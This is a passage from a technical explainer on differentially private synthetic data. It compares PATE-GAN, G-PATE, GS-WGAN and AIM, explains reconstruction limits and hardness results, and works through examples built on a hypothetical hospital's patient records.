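The student is needed because a vote has no useful gradient, as *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) points out. A small change to an artificial record usually leaves every vote unchanged, so the count doesn't show how the generator should improve. The student outputs a probability, which changes smoothly with the record. Since the student and the generator learn only from artificial records and noisy labels, both are post-processing of the votes.

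### One patient changes one vote

Suppose the hospital divides its 200,000 patients among 60 teachers, about 3,300 each. Removing Mrs Jones's record may change her teacher completely, but the other 59 were not trained on it, so at most one vote on each artificial record changes. This argument requires every other patient to stay with the same teacher when her record is removed. Assigning each patient by a separate random draw ensures this, but cutting a sorted list into 60 equal parts does not, because removing one name shifts others across the boundaries.

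The limit holds no matter how many of a teacher's records change. If all five of a patient's admissions go to the same teacher, they can affect only that teacher's vote, so the guarantee covers the whole patient. With DP-SGD, the hospital would have to merge the admissions or cap their number to cover the whole patient.

The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than the bell curve and a width set by its scale $b$. If the majority leads by $m$ votes, independent noise on the two counts reverses the result with probability

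$$q = \frac{2 + m/b}{4}\,e^{-m/b}.$$

If the teachers split 45 to 15 on a record and the noise scale is 10, the label comes out wrong about 6.2 percent of the time. If Mrs Jones's teacher switches sides, the split is 44 to 16 and the probability rises to 7.3 percent. The switch lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, a total change of 2, so each vote has an epsilon of 2/10, or 0.2. That epsilon allows a ratio of up to 1.22 between the two probabilities, and the actual ratio is 1.17. The PATE-GAN paper gives an epsilon of 0.1 for the same noise, and Ganev and colleagues found no explanation for the factor-of-two difference.

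With 10 teachers split 7 to 3, the same noise reverses the vote about 40 percent of the time, so the label is only slightly more reliable than a coin flip. More teachers give larger leads, but each has less data to learn from. Jordon and colleagues used one teacher per thousand records, which would mean 200 teachers for the hospital. If only 100 of its patients have some rare disease, about 60 percent of those teachers will never see a case and may well vote "fake" on any artificial one. Even so, Ganev and colleagues cite earlier work in which PATE did less damage to small groups than DP-SGD.

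### Cheap votes teach the student little

A single generator update requires 320 votes, because the student takes five steps on 64 records each. At an epsilon of 0.2 per vote, the total would add up to 64. PATE's accountant gets a much lower total by factoring in how far the teachers agree. When the lead is large, changing one teacher's vote hardly affects the label, so the label reveals little about anyone.

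The reduction in epsilon can be large. Under the accounting formula in PATE-GAN, with a noise scale of 10 and a delta of 1 in 100,000, a hundred votes have a total epsilon of about 11.8 if 10 teachers split 7 to 3 every time, about 5.3 if 60 teachers split 45 to 15, and about 1.5 if all 60 agree.

Teachers agree most readily about records that are obviously fake. As the generator improves, its records become harder to tell from real ones, so the votes move towards an even split and each vote uses more of the privacy budget. A unanimous vote uses little of the budget, but a student trained only on records labelled "fake" gives the generator no useful signal. In *G-PATE* (2021), Long, Wang and colleagues say PATE-GAN's key limitation is that it works only if the generator happens to produce some realistic records early on.

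Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020) report this failure in *GS-WGAN*, where they tried PATE-GAN on images. All the teachers soon rejected every generated image, the gradients vanished, and training got stuck within 1,000 iterations. Changing the starting values, network sizes and number of steps did not fix it. For tables, Jordon and colleagues had reported that choosing the generator's random input carefully solved the problem.

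Their main test used a table of 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained 12 kinds of classifier on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. At epsilon 1, the average area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.874, against 0.858 for DPGAN. The difference is small, and Ganev and colleagues could not reproduce the paper's results with any of six public versions of the code.

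### Voting on gradients

G-PATE removes the student. Long and colleagues reasoned that if a hospital publishes only the generator, only the information reaching the generator has to be private. For each artificial record, every teacher computes a gradient, which indicates how to change the record so that the teacher would be less able to tell it is artificial. The teachers then vote on the gradient itself, and the generator learns to produce the corrected record.

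Voting requires a short list of options, but a gradient consists of continuous numbers, so G-PATE divides the range of each number into bins. Each teacher votes for the bin that contains its value, and if the winning bin has enough support after noise is added, the bin's midpoint becomes the answer. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and holding 784 votes per image would use far too much of the privacy budget. G-PATE therefore first multiplies the gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to 10 numbers, holds 10 votes, and expands the result again. The matrix doesn't depend on the data, so it uses none of the privacy budget. The method suits images because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so a few numbers can carry much of the gradient.

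In *Scalable Differentially Private Generative Student Model via PATE*, the first version of the work, Long, Lin and colleagues (2019) used 2,000 teachers with 30 images each for MNIST at epsilon 10. At epsilon 1, classifiers trained on the synthetic digits were 42.4 percent accurate with 2,000 teachers, 52.2 percent with 3,000 and 56.3 percent with 4,000, although each of the 4,000 had only 15 images. The noise levels also differed, so the teachers may not account for the whole gain. With their version of DPGAN, accuracy was 40.4 percent.

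At epsilon 10, the G-PATE paper reported classifier accuracy of 80.9 percent for G-PATE and 80.1 percent for DPGAN. When Chen and colleagues ran the published G-PATE code with the same number of teachers, noise levels and projection, a similar type of classifier reached only 51 percent. Neither paper explains the difference, so G-PATE's accuracy on images is uncertain by about 30 points.

On the credit card table, Long and colleagues reported an average AUC over four classifiers of 0.907 for G-PATE at epsilon 1, against 0.887 for PATE-GAN. They used 0.01 of the epsilon for a noisy estimate of the share of fraudulent transactions, which PATE-GAN had treated as public knowledge. An ordinary GAN without privacy scored only 0.903, which suggests that it was not a demanding standard.

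DataLens, which several of the same researchers published in 2021, compresses the gradients differently. Each teacher keeps only the largest entries of its gradient and reduces each to plus or minus one. The program sums these signs across teachers, adds noise, and passes on the entries whose noisy total is far enough from zero.

### Noise between the two networks

Chen and colleagues kept the idea of protecting only the generator and dropped the votes. In their GS-WGAN, noise goes directly onto the gradient that a discriminator returns for each artificial record. By the chain rule, the gradient for the generator's parameters $\theta_G$ has two factors:

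$$\nabla_{\theta_G} \mathcal{L}_G = \nabla_{G(z)} \mathcal{L}_G \cdot J_{\theta_G} G(z).$$

The first factor indicates how the artificial record $G(z)$ should change, and it depends on the real data because it comes from the discriminator. The second, the Jacobian $J$, describes how the record responds to the generator's parameters. It is computed without any real records, so only the first factor needs clipping and noise. For an MNIST image, that factor has 784 numbers, whereas the noise in Bie and colleagues' DPGAN covered all 1.72 million parameters of the discriminator. The norm of the noise is still dozens of times that of the gradient for a single image, and the generator learns only because the noise averages out over many images and updates.

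The clipping does little damage here, thanks to the Wasserstein loss, the same kind that DTGAN uses. The discriminator gives each record a score instead of a probability, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}[D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[D(\tilde{x})] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla D(\hat{x})\rVert - 1)^2\big],$$

where $x$ is a real record, $\tilde{x}$ an artificial one, $\hat{x}$ a random blend of the two, and $\lambda$ the weight of the last term. The first two terms reward high scores for real records and low scores for artificial ones. On their own, they would let the discriminator improve its loss endlessly by multiplying all its scores. The last term prevents this by penalising any slope other than 1, and in theory the best discriminator has a slope of 1 almost everywhere. Since the generator's loss is just $-D(G(z))$, the gradient it receives is this slope, and its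 length is close to 1.

Clipping gradients to length 1 then removes very little. With a standard GAN loss, Chen and colleagues measured gradient lengths of 12 on average, with a spread of 10, so any clipping norm small enough to keep the noise tolerable cut most gradients drastically. Clipping is still needed because the penalty encourages a slope of 1 but doesn't guarantee it. But the hospital no longer has to use part of its privacy budget to search for a good clipping norm.

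Leaving the discriminator free of noise raises the sensitivity to a single record. In DP-SGD, one record adds one clipped vector to a sum, but here it can alter the whole discriminator, and the gradient the discriminator returns might even point the opposite way. Two vectors of length 1 can be 2 apart, so the sensitivity is 2. The privacy loss also grows with the number of artificial images in an update, because each image gets its own gradient. At the noise level that Chen and colleagues used, a single update on ten images would exceed an epsilon of 10 if every discriminator had seen all the data.

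For that reason they trained 1,000 discriminators on separate subsets of MNIST, 60 images each, and picked one at random for every generator update. Over 20,000 updates, each discriminator is picked about 20 times. As with the random batches in DP-SGD, this random choice greatly reduces the privacy loss, if the hospital keeps secret which discriminator was used for each update. The privacy accounting must also treat all the images in one update as a single draw, since they all pass through the same discriminator.

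In return, the discriminators can train for as long as the hospital likes. Chen and colleagues trained each one on the private images for 2,000 rounds, against a throwaway generator, before the private training began, and this did not count towards epsilon. Splitting the data into more, smaller subsets strengthens privacy but leaves each discriminator with less data to train on, and going from 1,000 subsets to 1,500 did not reliably improve the images.

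At epsilon 10, GS-WGAN's MNIST images had an FID of 61.3, compared with 179.2 for a DPGAN with one discriminator step per generator step. A neural network classifier was 80 percent accurate when trained on GS-WGAN's images and 63 percent accurate when trained on DPGAN's. Random forests did better with DPGAN's images, reaching 63 percent accuracy compared with 52 percent for GS-WGAN's. Privacy accounts for only a small part of GS-WGAN's shortfall in accuracy. Without privacy, Chen and colleagues' GAN still gave the neural network an accuracy of only 84 percent, while the non-private GAN in Bie and colleagues' tests reached 97 percent.

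### Subsets of a medical table

Chen and colleagues tested only images. Nieminen, Pahikkala and Airola, in *Empirical evaluation of amplifying privacy by subsampling for GANs* (2023), adapted GS-WGAN to a table of 70,000 people with 12 columns, including age, height, weight, blood pressure, smoking and cardiovascular disease. They varied the number of discriminators and trained a logistic regression on the synthetic records to predict the disease. On real people's records, the regression had an AUC of 0.795 when trained on real data and 0.788 when trained on the output of a non-private GAN.

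| Discriminators | Records for each | Epsilon | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 280 | 63.0 | 0.752 |
| 500 | 140 | 34.8 | 0.717 |
| 750 | about 93 | 13.9 | 0.715 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 14.7 | 0.687 |
| 1,500 | about 47 | 6.45 | 0.717 |

With 1,500 discriminators, the GAN reached the same AUC as with 500 at less than a fifth of the epsilon. The trend is uneven. The run with 1,000 discriminators did worse than the runs with the next lower and next higher numbers, and the one with 750 improved to 0.751 when training continued to an epsilon of 18. Nieminen and colleagues trained one generator per setting, saved it 40 times during training, and picked the version that scored best on real test data. This selection biases the results upward, and the stated epsilons do not account for it.

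The synthetic table matched the real data much less closely than one would expect from the prediction scores. The correlation between height and weight was 0.38 in the real data but −0.32 in the synthetic data made with 1,500 discriminators. The correlation between the two blood pressure readings fell from 0.64 to zero. Rare answers, such as "yes" to drinking alcohol, often became rarer. A researcher could have used this file to build a tolerable model for predicting heart disease, but would have wrongly concluded from it that taller people tend to weigh less.

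Nieminen and colleagues suggest that images are damaged less because their pixels depend on one another, which spreads the damage evenly over the picture, whereas a table can lose nearly all the signal in a single column. They used only one dataset, partly because training and testing with 1,500 discriminators took more than 15 hours on three graphics processors. Fang and colleagues' DP-CTGAN scored higher on the same data, but Nieminen and colleagues say that it isn't differentially private at all because it oversamples rows.

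### Which networks must stay secret

| Design | Where the noise goes | May be published | Must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN | discriminator's gradients | generator and discriminator | no network |
| PATE-GAN | vote counts | generator and student | teachers |
| G-PATE, DataLens | combined gradients from the teachers | generator | teachers |
| GS-WGAN | gradient for each artificial record | generator | all discriminators |

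The secret networks are as sensitive as the patients' files. A discriminator trained without noise on 47 people may well score them higher than other people, so anyone who has it can enter Mrs Jones's record and guess from the score whether she was one of the 47. Ganev and colleagues note that with PATE-GAN, an outsider can query only the student, which is already private. The hospital should delete the other networks after training or guard them like the original data.

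The hospital must also keep GS-WGAN's discriminators out of later steps. With DPGAN, it can use the discriminator to score the finished records and discard the least plausible ones, because this is still post-processing. Doing the same with GS-WGAN's discriminators would break the guarantee, because private information would bypass the noise.

GS-WGAN can be useful when several hospitals work together, because each can keep its own discriminator and send out only noisy gradients, without having to trust the central server. The privacy guarantee then covers all the data a participant holds. Chen and colleagues tested this on handwriting from many separate users and obtained recognisable characters, but at an epsilon of 599, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

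With voting methods, even the value of epsilon can reveal information about patients. PATE's accountant computes epsilon from how much the teachers agreed, which depends on the patients' records. The original PATE therefore adds noise to epsilon before releasing it, but Ganev and colleagues found that PATE-GAN outputs the exact value.

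## Why one private dataset cannot answer every question

Early researchers presented private GANs as convenient as well as private. Boob and colleagues told the judges of the NIST challenge that many older methods need a list of statistics or learning tasks and represent the data well only for those, which keeps analysts from trying something new. They wrote that a private GAN needs no such list and "will continue to perform well for unknown research questions". Tantipongpipat and colleagues similarly argued that sharing whole datasets lets analysts use their own tools instead of sending questions to whoever holds the data.

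If a hospital trained one differentially private generator and published one synthetic file, researchers could run any analysis on it. Every analysis would be private, but the results might not be accurate.

### Accurate answers to everything would expose the patients

In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved a limit that applies to every method of publishing statistics. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes the textbook version of their result: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

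Suppose an attacker knows who the hospital's 200,000 patients are and wants to learn which of them were readmitted. Each question is about how many patients in a given set were readmitted, and every published answer is within $E$ of the true count. The attacker searches for a list of guesses, one yes or no per patient, that agrees with all the answers to within $E$. At least one such list exists, because the true list meets this condition.

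For the set of patients whom the attacker's list wrongly marks as readmitted, the true count of readmissions is zero, while the count from the list is the size of the set. Both counts are within $E$ of the published answer, so the set has at most $2E$ patients. The same reasoning applies to the patients wrongly marked as not readmitted, so the list has at most $4E$ errors. If every answer is accurate to within 1 percent of the hospital's 200,000 patients, $E$ is 2,000 and the attacker is right about at least 192,000 of them.

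This attack needs an answer for every possible set of patients, and there are far more sets than any computer could list. Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that needs far fewer answers. Blum, Ligett and Roth (2013) report in *A Learning Theory Approach to Noninteractive Database Privacy* that this second attack only needs the number of questions to grow somewhat faster than the number of patients $n$, provided that the errors are well below $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 447 for the hospital.

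Synthetic data has the same limit, because anyone can use a published file to compute an answer to any question about its columns. If those columns are detailed enough to tell patients apart, then for any set of patients there is some property that only their records share. Jonathan Ullman, in *What is Synthetic Data?*, therefore calls the synthetic format "something of a red herring"; the important choice is which statistics to preserve.

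A differentially private algorithm cannot allow such a reconstruction, so it must answer some questions inaccurately. Blum and colleagues quantify this using the *VC dimension* of a class of questions, which is the size of the largest set of possible records from which the questions can pick out every subset. Twenty yes/no columns allow 1,048,576 different records, and if every property of a record counts as a question, the VC dimension is the same number. Their theorem applies here because the VC dimension is at least twice the number of patients. It implies that at an epsilon of 1, with neighbours defined by replacement, no private method can reliably keep all its errors below about 13 percentage points.

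Most of these questions are absurd, such as whether a record appears on an arbitrary list of half a million combinations. The three-way marginals of the same 20 columns contain only 9,120 counts, and their VC dimension is at most 13, so the theorem puts no limit on their accuracy in a hospital of this size. The hospital may therefore be able to promise accuracy for a limited list of questions, though not for every question.

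### Dividing a fixed budget

The length of the list matters because all its statistics share one privacy budget. Suppose the hospital sets a total rho of 0.1, which implies an epsilon of about 2.5 at a delta of one in a million. If it measures $k$ marginals with equal noise, each gets a rho of $0.1/k$, and the noise on every count has standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{2\rho}} = \sqrt{5k}.$$

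| Marginals measured | Number of marginals | Noise per count | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single two-way marginal | 1 | 2.2 | 50,000 |
| all two-way marginals | 190 | 31 | 50,000 |
| all three-way marginals | 1,140 | 75 | 25,000 |
| all ten-way marginals | 184,756 | 961 | 195 |

A hospital with 200,000 patients can release all the three-way marginals accurately enough for common groups, since an error of 75 in a count of 25,000 is 0.3 percent. But if only 100 patients share a rare diagnosis, splitting them by sex and readmission leaves about 25 in each cell, and noise of 75 hides those counts. In the ten-way marginals, the noise hides even an average count.

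Overlap between the tables recovers some accuracy. An analyst can work out the number of women from 19 of the 190 two-way marginals, and averaging the 19 estimates reduces the error to about 10. But if the hospital had measured only the number of women, the error would have been 2.2.

The hospital could also avoid choosing by measuring the full table of all 1,048,576 combinations once, with noise of 2.2 per cell. Any count about the 20 columns is then a sum of cells, but the noise adds up too. The number of women with diabetes is the sum of a quarter of the cells (262,144) and has an error of about 1,145, compared with 31 if the hospital had measured all the two-way marginals. The cells hold 0.19 patients on average, and replacing negative counts with zero, as Ponomareva and colleagues describe for this method, would add more than 750,000 fictitious patients to the file.

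### Patterns that nobody measured

Shortening the list uses less of the privacy budget but leaves some patterns unmeasured. Suppose 100 patients take only drug A, 100 take only drug B, 100 take both and 100 take neither, and the patients who return to hospital are exactly those who took only one drug.

| | Patients | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| neither drug | 100 | 0 |
| only A | 100 | 100 |
| only B | 100 | 100 |
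| both drugs | 100 | 0 |

Every two-way marginal of this table has 100 patients in each cell. Half of the patients who took A were readmitted, as were half of those who did not, and the same is true of B. These marginals are the same as they would be if the columns were independent. A generator that fits them perfectly and adds no further structure gives all four groups a readmission rate of 50 percent. The three-way marginal would have revealed the pattern, but the same kind of pattern with three drugs would not appear in any three-way marginal.

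Real interactions are rarely so extreme, but Ponomareva and colleagues note that even an error-free fitting method cannot reconstruct patterns that the measurements missed, and that there are generally no guarantees for questions someone thinks of later.

Synthetic data can still reproduce a pattern that was not measured. If patients' neighbourhoods affect readmission only through their diagnoses, the neighbourhood-diagnosis and diagnosis-readmission marginals are enough to reproduce the link between neighbourhood and readmission. An analyst cannot tell from the synthetic file whether that condition holds.

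A list of statistics to preserve can also support analyses that nobody planned. *Private Regression via Data-Dependent Sufficient Statistic Perturbation* (Ferrando and Sheldon, 2024) shows that two-way marginals contain everything an ordinary linear regression on categorical or binned columns needs. The regression uses the data only through sums of products of two columns, and a two-way marginal determines each such sum. A hospital that preserves all two-way marginals therefore covers every linear regression on those columns, as long as the model has no interaction terms, which the drug example would need. The hospital must still list the statistics an analysis depends on, even if it doesn't foresee the analysis itself.

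### A vast class of questions, if someone names it

The noise in the table above grows with the square root of the number of marginals. Blum, Ligett and Roth proved in 2008 that a private algorithm can answer very large classes of questions much more accurately than this.

1. List every possible table with a certain small number of rows.
2. Score each one by its largest error on any question in the class, compared with the real data.
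3. Publish one of them, chosen at random with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon n \cdot \text{error}/2}$.

Small tables are enough because a random sample of about $\ln|C|/\alpha^2$ rows from any dataset, where $|C|$ is the number of questions, can answer all of them to within $\alpha$. Step 3 is private because replacing one patient changes each score by at most $1/n$. The number of questions affects the error bound only through the VC dimension:

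$$\alpha \le c\left(\frac{\text{VC}(C)\,\ln|X| + \ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of possible records, $\beta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $c$ is a constant. The VC dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of questions. Squaring the number of questions doubles that logarithm, which raises the error bound by only about a quarter.

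This is a poor choice for a short list. For the hospital's 9,120 three-way counts at an epsilon of 1, the guaranteed error bound is roughly 20 percentage points with constants included, whereas adding noise directly to each count typically gives errors well below one point.

Synthetic data has the advantage over independent noise when the list of questions is enormous. With 100 yes/no columns, the ten-way marginals contain about 18 quadrillion counts, and at a rho of 0.1 independent noise would add an error of about 9 million to each. Hardt and Rothblum developed private multiplicative weights, a method that repeatedly finds a badly answered question and adjusts the synthetic distribution to correct it. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) gives the method's error rate. Leaving out constant factors, the error is about 15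 percentage points for these counts, with 200,000 patients, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million. That is still a large error, but it is far smaller than the error from independent noise.

These results do not support the promise made for GANs. The scores in step 2 depend only on the questions in the class, which Blum and colleagues describe as "large but specified a-priori", so the guarantee does not cover other questions. It also limits only absolute error, so a disease that affects one patient in a thousand could vanish from the file without violating the guarantee.

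The algorithm is also impractical. For the hospital's 20-column dataset, step 1 would list all possible tables of several hundred rows, and the number of such tables has thousands of digits. The guarantee also requires each column to have a finite set of possible values. For a continuous measurement, Blum and colleagues prove that no private method can always accurately answer even simple range questions, such as how many patients have a blood glucose between two given levels. They give a fast algorithm for these questions when the measurement is rounded to a fixed scale.

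### Why the rows are the hard part

Ullman and Vadhan (2020), in *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, showed that if one-way functions exist, a cleverer algorithm cannot in general avoid the enormous list, even for two-way marginals. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, there is a fixed error $\gamma$ such that no efficient private algorithm can turn every table into synthetic data whose two-way marginals are all within $\gamma$ of the real ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of columns. Adding patients does not help, as long as their number also grows no faster than such a power.

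Releasing the marginals themselves is easy. A table with $d$ yes/no columns has at most about $(2d)^2$ two-way counts, and a program can quickly add noise to all of them. The difficult part is finding synthetic rows that match the counts.

Ullman and Vadhan illustrate this with a table in which every row solves the same logic puzzle, which consists of many small conditions on three columns each. Noisy counts would show that nearly all rows satisfy each condition. A synthetic table that matches these counts has to contain rows that satisfy most of the conditions at once. Copying a real row would be easy but would expose a patient, so whoever makes the table has to come close to solving the puzzle, and for some puzzles that is infeasible.

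The proof builds such puzzles from digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each row encodes a signed message in a redundant form that lets the signature be checked through conditions on just a few columns. If the synthetic data is accurate, an attacker can decode a validly signed message from it. The algorithm has leaked a record if that message was in the original table, and has forged a signature if it was not.

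The theorem is about the worst case, and no hospital's records consist of encoded signatures. Ullman points out in *What is Synthetic Data?* that GANs and sparse graphical models can typically be fitted efficiently to realistic data. The theorem also concerns how the running time grows as columns are added. A computer can easily hold the full table for 20 columns, which has a million cells, but the table for 60 columns would have more than a quintillion.

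The theorem applies to every efficient method that outputs synthetic rows, so it is no reason to prefer marginal-based generators to GANs. Boob and colleagues had presented speed as an advantage of GANs over the algorithm of Blum, Ligett and Roth, which takes exponential time. The theorem implies that a fast private GAN cannot also guarantee accuracy on all two-way marginals of every table. *Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (2026) extends this kind of hardness result to continuous data.

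There are several ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. *Covariance's Loss is Privacy's Gain* (2021) describes an efficient algorithm that preserves most, but not all, marginals over few columns. If it got 99 percent of the hospital's 1,140 three-way marginals right, about 11 would still be wrong, and a researcher could not tell from the file which ones. Another option, according to *Private sampling* (2021), is to require accuracy only for typical data. The algorithm in *Faster Private Release of Marginals on Small Databases* (2013) returns a list of answers instead of synthetic rows.

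Ghazi and colleagues keep both the rows and the guarantee but restrict the questions. They draw a graph that links each question to the columns it uses and compute its *treewidth*, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. The running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but only polynomially with the number of columns. If the hospital asks for a chain of marginals, such as age and diagnosis, diagnosis and drug, and drug and readmission, the treewidth is 2 regardless of the chain's length. The treewidth rises to 99 if the hospital asks for all pairs of 100 columns. Specifying fewer questions can therefore make private synthetic data faster to compute as well as more accurate.

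### General resemblance as the goal

Ponomareva and colleagues divide generators by whether they use a workload, the list of analyses a user has named. A *workload-adaptive* method, such as AIM, selects what to measure based on that list. A *workload-agnostic* method is designed to produce data that generally resembles the real data. This division differs from the one between marginal-based and neural-network methods. MST, for example, measures marginals but is workload-agnostic, because it selects them by how strongly the columns are related. Adaptive methods can be inaccurate for analyses outside their workload, but users can reduce this risk by naming a broad workload, such as all three-way marginals.

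Some workload-agnostic methods guarantee a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic data, which is roughly how far one would have to move the records to turn one dataset into the other. A small distance ensures accurate answers to every *smooth* question, meaning one whose answer changes little when a record changes a little. This guarantee seems well suited to analysts who don't know their questions in advance.

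The guarantee weakens quickly as columns are added. *Private Synthetic Data Generation in Bounded Memory* (2024) cites a proof that the distance cannot in general be smaller than about $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ records with $d$ numerical columns, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants, for 200,000 patients this limit is 0.002 with two columns, 0.09 with five and 0.54 with twenty. An error of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes the guarantee useless, and halving it would take about a million times as many patients.

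### What a GAN's loss rewards

A private GAN is workload-agnostic and lacks even this kind of guarantee. If the discriminator never learns the link between two drugs and readmission, the generator is not penalized for getting that link wrong. What the discriminator learns depends on the network's design, the clipping, the noise and when training stops. The hospital cannot use any of these to list the statistics that the synthetic data will preserve.

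Synthetic data from a GAN also has no error bound for individual statistics. If the hospital releases a noisy marginal, it can publish the noise level, so a researcher knows that a count of 500 is typically off by about 31. A GAN's file might also contain 500 such patients, but nobody can derive a margin of error for that number from the training procedure. In their challenge entry, Boob and colleagues named the lack of any theoretical accuracy guarantee as the main disadvantage of private GANs.

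In GAN theory, an ideal generator would preserve every statistic. A differentially private generator cannot do this for the real patients' table, because its output would then give the correct answer to every question about those patients. A private GAN must get some statistics wrong, and its training does not record which ones. In Nieminen and colleagues' synthetic table, the correlation between height and weight was one of the statistics that came out wrong.

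Boob and colleagues advocated general-purpose private GANs, but they also expected that knowing the task would let them improve accuracy significantly. In that case, they proposed to set aside some real data and privately train a model for the task on it. They would then test this model on synthetic data from each saved version of the generator and use a noisy comparison to select the best versions.

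### When a joint model can serve unforeseen questions

These limits concern worst cases and the particular patients in the table, while researchers usually want to learn about the population. A generator that had learned the population's distribution would answer unforeseen questions roughly as well as a fresh sample of patients. Its counts for the hospital's own 200,000 patients would be off by ordinary sampling error, which has a standard deviation of about 224 for a trait that half of them share. That error is of the same order as $\sqrt{n}$, and the efficient version of Dinur and Nissim's attack works only when errors are well below that, so the reconstruction limit does not rule out such a generator.

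The difficulty is learning the distribution through the noise, which is easier when the columns vary together in only a few ways. For example, twenty blood measurements might mostly reflect two underlying conditions, such as kidney and liver function. Ponomareva and colleagues cite several methods that achieve smaller errors on data with such a low intrinsic dimension. If the error depended on two dimensions instead of twenty, the Wasserstein figure for the hospital would fall from 0.54 to 0.002. Images are also easier because their pixels are closely related.

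A joint model also has an advantage when the important structure spans many columns and small marginals miss it. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison between AIM and DP-TBART, a private transformer that generates a row one value at a time. AIM did better on the ordinary tables. DP-TBART did much better on passages from Wikipedia and on Dyck-k, an artificial dataset that its developers designed as a worst case for workload-based methods. Dyck sequences are strings of several types of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, possibly far away. Counts over two or three positions reveal little about whether a whole string is balanced. The comparison shows that a joint model can capture what marginals miss, though DP-TBART is not a GAN.

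Some unforeseen uses don't need much accuracy. *The fundamental trilemma of synthetic data generation*, a blog post by the privacy software company Tumult Labs, gives the example of engineers who are testing a system and only need records in the right format. It also describes analysts who try out ideas on synthetic data and later request access to the real data for a more precise analysis.

For other uses, the hospital would have to find out whether its own data is the favourable kind. It can compare the synthetic records with the real ones, but this covers only the statistics it chooses to compare, and it uses some of the privacy budget if the hospital publishes or acts on the result.

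## Building synthetic data for a chosen analysis

If the hospital knows which analyses researchers plan to run, it can spend its privacy budget on the statistics those analyses use. Marginal-based generators do this directly. A GAN's loss function provides no way to specify those statistics, so people who want to tailor a neural generator to a task have removed the discriminator, given it a prediction task, or corrected the synthetic records after training.

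### From noisy tables to records

Many marginal-based generators follow three steps described by McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021) in *Winning the NIST Contest*. First, an expert or an algorithm *selects* a set of marginals. The program then *measures* each one with Gaussian noise. Finally, it *generates* data by estimating a distribution over whole records that fits the noisy marginals and drawing rows from it. Measuring uses privacy budget, and so does selecting if the choice depends on the real data, but generating uses none because it is post-processing.

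A program called Private-PGM makes the estimate. Many distributions usually fit the same marginals, and Private-PGM returns one that adds no links between columns beyond those the marginals imply. If no marginals connect two columns, directly or through other columns, the two are independent in that distribution.

McKenna's team developed the method for a 2018 contest in which NIST asked for private versions of 1940 census data with 98 columns. The scoring rules amounted to a workload. NIST checked 100 three-column marginals, drawn at random from 152,096, along with 300 questions about roughly ten columns each, and income inequality and the gender pay gap in each city. A single marginal of sex, city and wage contains everything needed to calculate the inequality and the pay gap. Entrants could study a public table for Colorado, and the team used it to choose their marginals, so the choice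 caused no privacy loss. Their program won the final round.

### One round of AIM

Most hospitals have no public table so similar to their own. AIM (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) privately selects marginals one at a time, guided by a workload in which the user weights each marginal.

1. Add to the workload every smaller marginal that a listed one contains.
2. Measure the single columns among these, and fit a model in which the columns are independent.
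3. Score every candidate marginal by how badly the model fits it, and pick one at random, strongly favouring high scores.
4. Measure that marginal with Gaussian noise.
5. Refit the model to all the noisy tables so far.
6. Set the noise for the next round and return to step 3. When the budget runs out, draw the synthetic records.

To follow one round, suppose that each of the eight patients in the earlier table stands for 25,000 identical patients, so the hospital has 200,000 in total. The researchers want readmission by diagnosis, with a weight of 2, and diagnosis by age group, with a weight of 1, neither of which involves sex. The total privacy budget is a rho of 0.1.

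AIM initially plans for 16 rounds per column, here 64, and reserves 90 percent of the budget for measuring and 10 percent for selecting. The noise multiplier is therefore $\sigma = \sqrt{64/(2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1)}$, or about 18.9. The score of a marginal $r$ is

$$q_r = w_r\left(\lVert M_r(D) - M_r(\hat{p})\rVert_1 - \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma\, n_r\right).$$

The first term in the brackets adds up the cell-by-cell differences between the real table $M_r(D)$ and the model's version $M_r(\hat{p})$. The second is the error that noise alone would cause in a table of $n_r$ cells. The score thus estimates how much a measurement would improve the model. To get $w_r$, AIM multiplies the weight of each listed marginal by the number of columns it shares with $r$ and adds the results. For diagnosis by readmission, this is $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$.

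| Candidate | Error of the model | Error from noise | $w_r$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age group by diagnosis | 162,500 | 135 | 4 | 649,000 |
| diagnosis by readmission | 87,500 | 90 | 5 | 437,000 |

The single columns, which AIM has just measured, score close to zero. AIM then applies the *exponential mechanism*, which picks $r$ with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon' q_r/(2\Delta)}$. $\Delta$ is the largest $w_r$, which is the most that one patient can change any score, and $\varepsilon'$ is this round's selection budget, about 0.035. With so many patients, AIM is practically certain to choose age group by diagnosis, even though the researchers gave the other table twice the weight. If there were only the original eight patients, every score would be negative, because the noise in a measurement would outweigh any improvement it could make to the model.

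AIM now adds noise to the nine cells. The 50,000 asthma patients under 40 might come out as 50,014, and an empty cell as −11. Private-PGM refits the model, which now links age to diagnosis but still treats readmission as independent of both, so 37.5 percent of the model's heart-failure patients are readmitted. In the second round, AIM picks the table of diagnosis by readmission, and the rate rises to the correct two-thirds, apart from a little noise.

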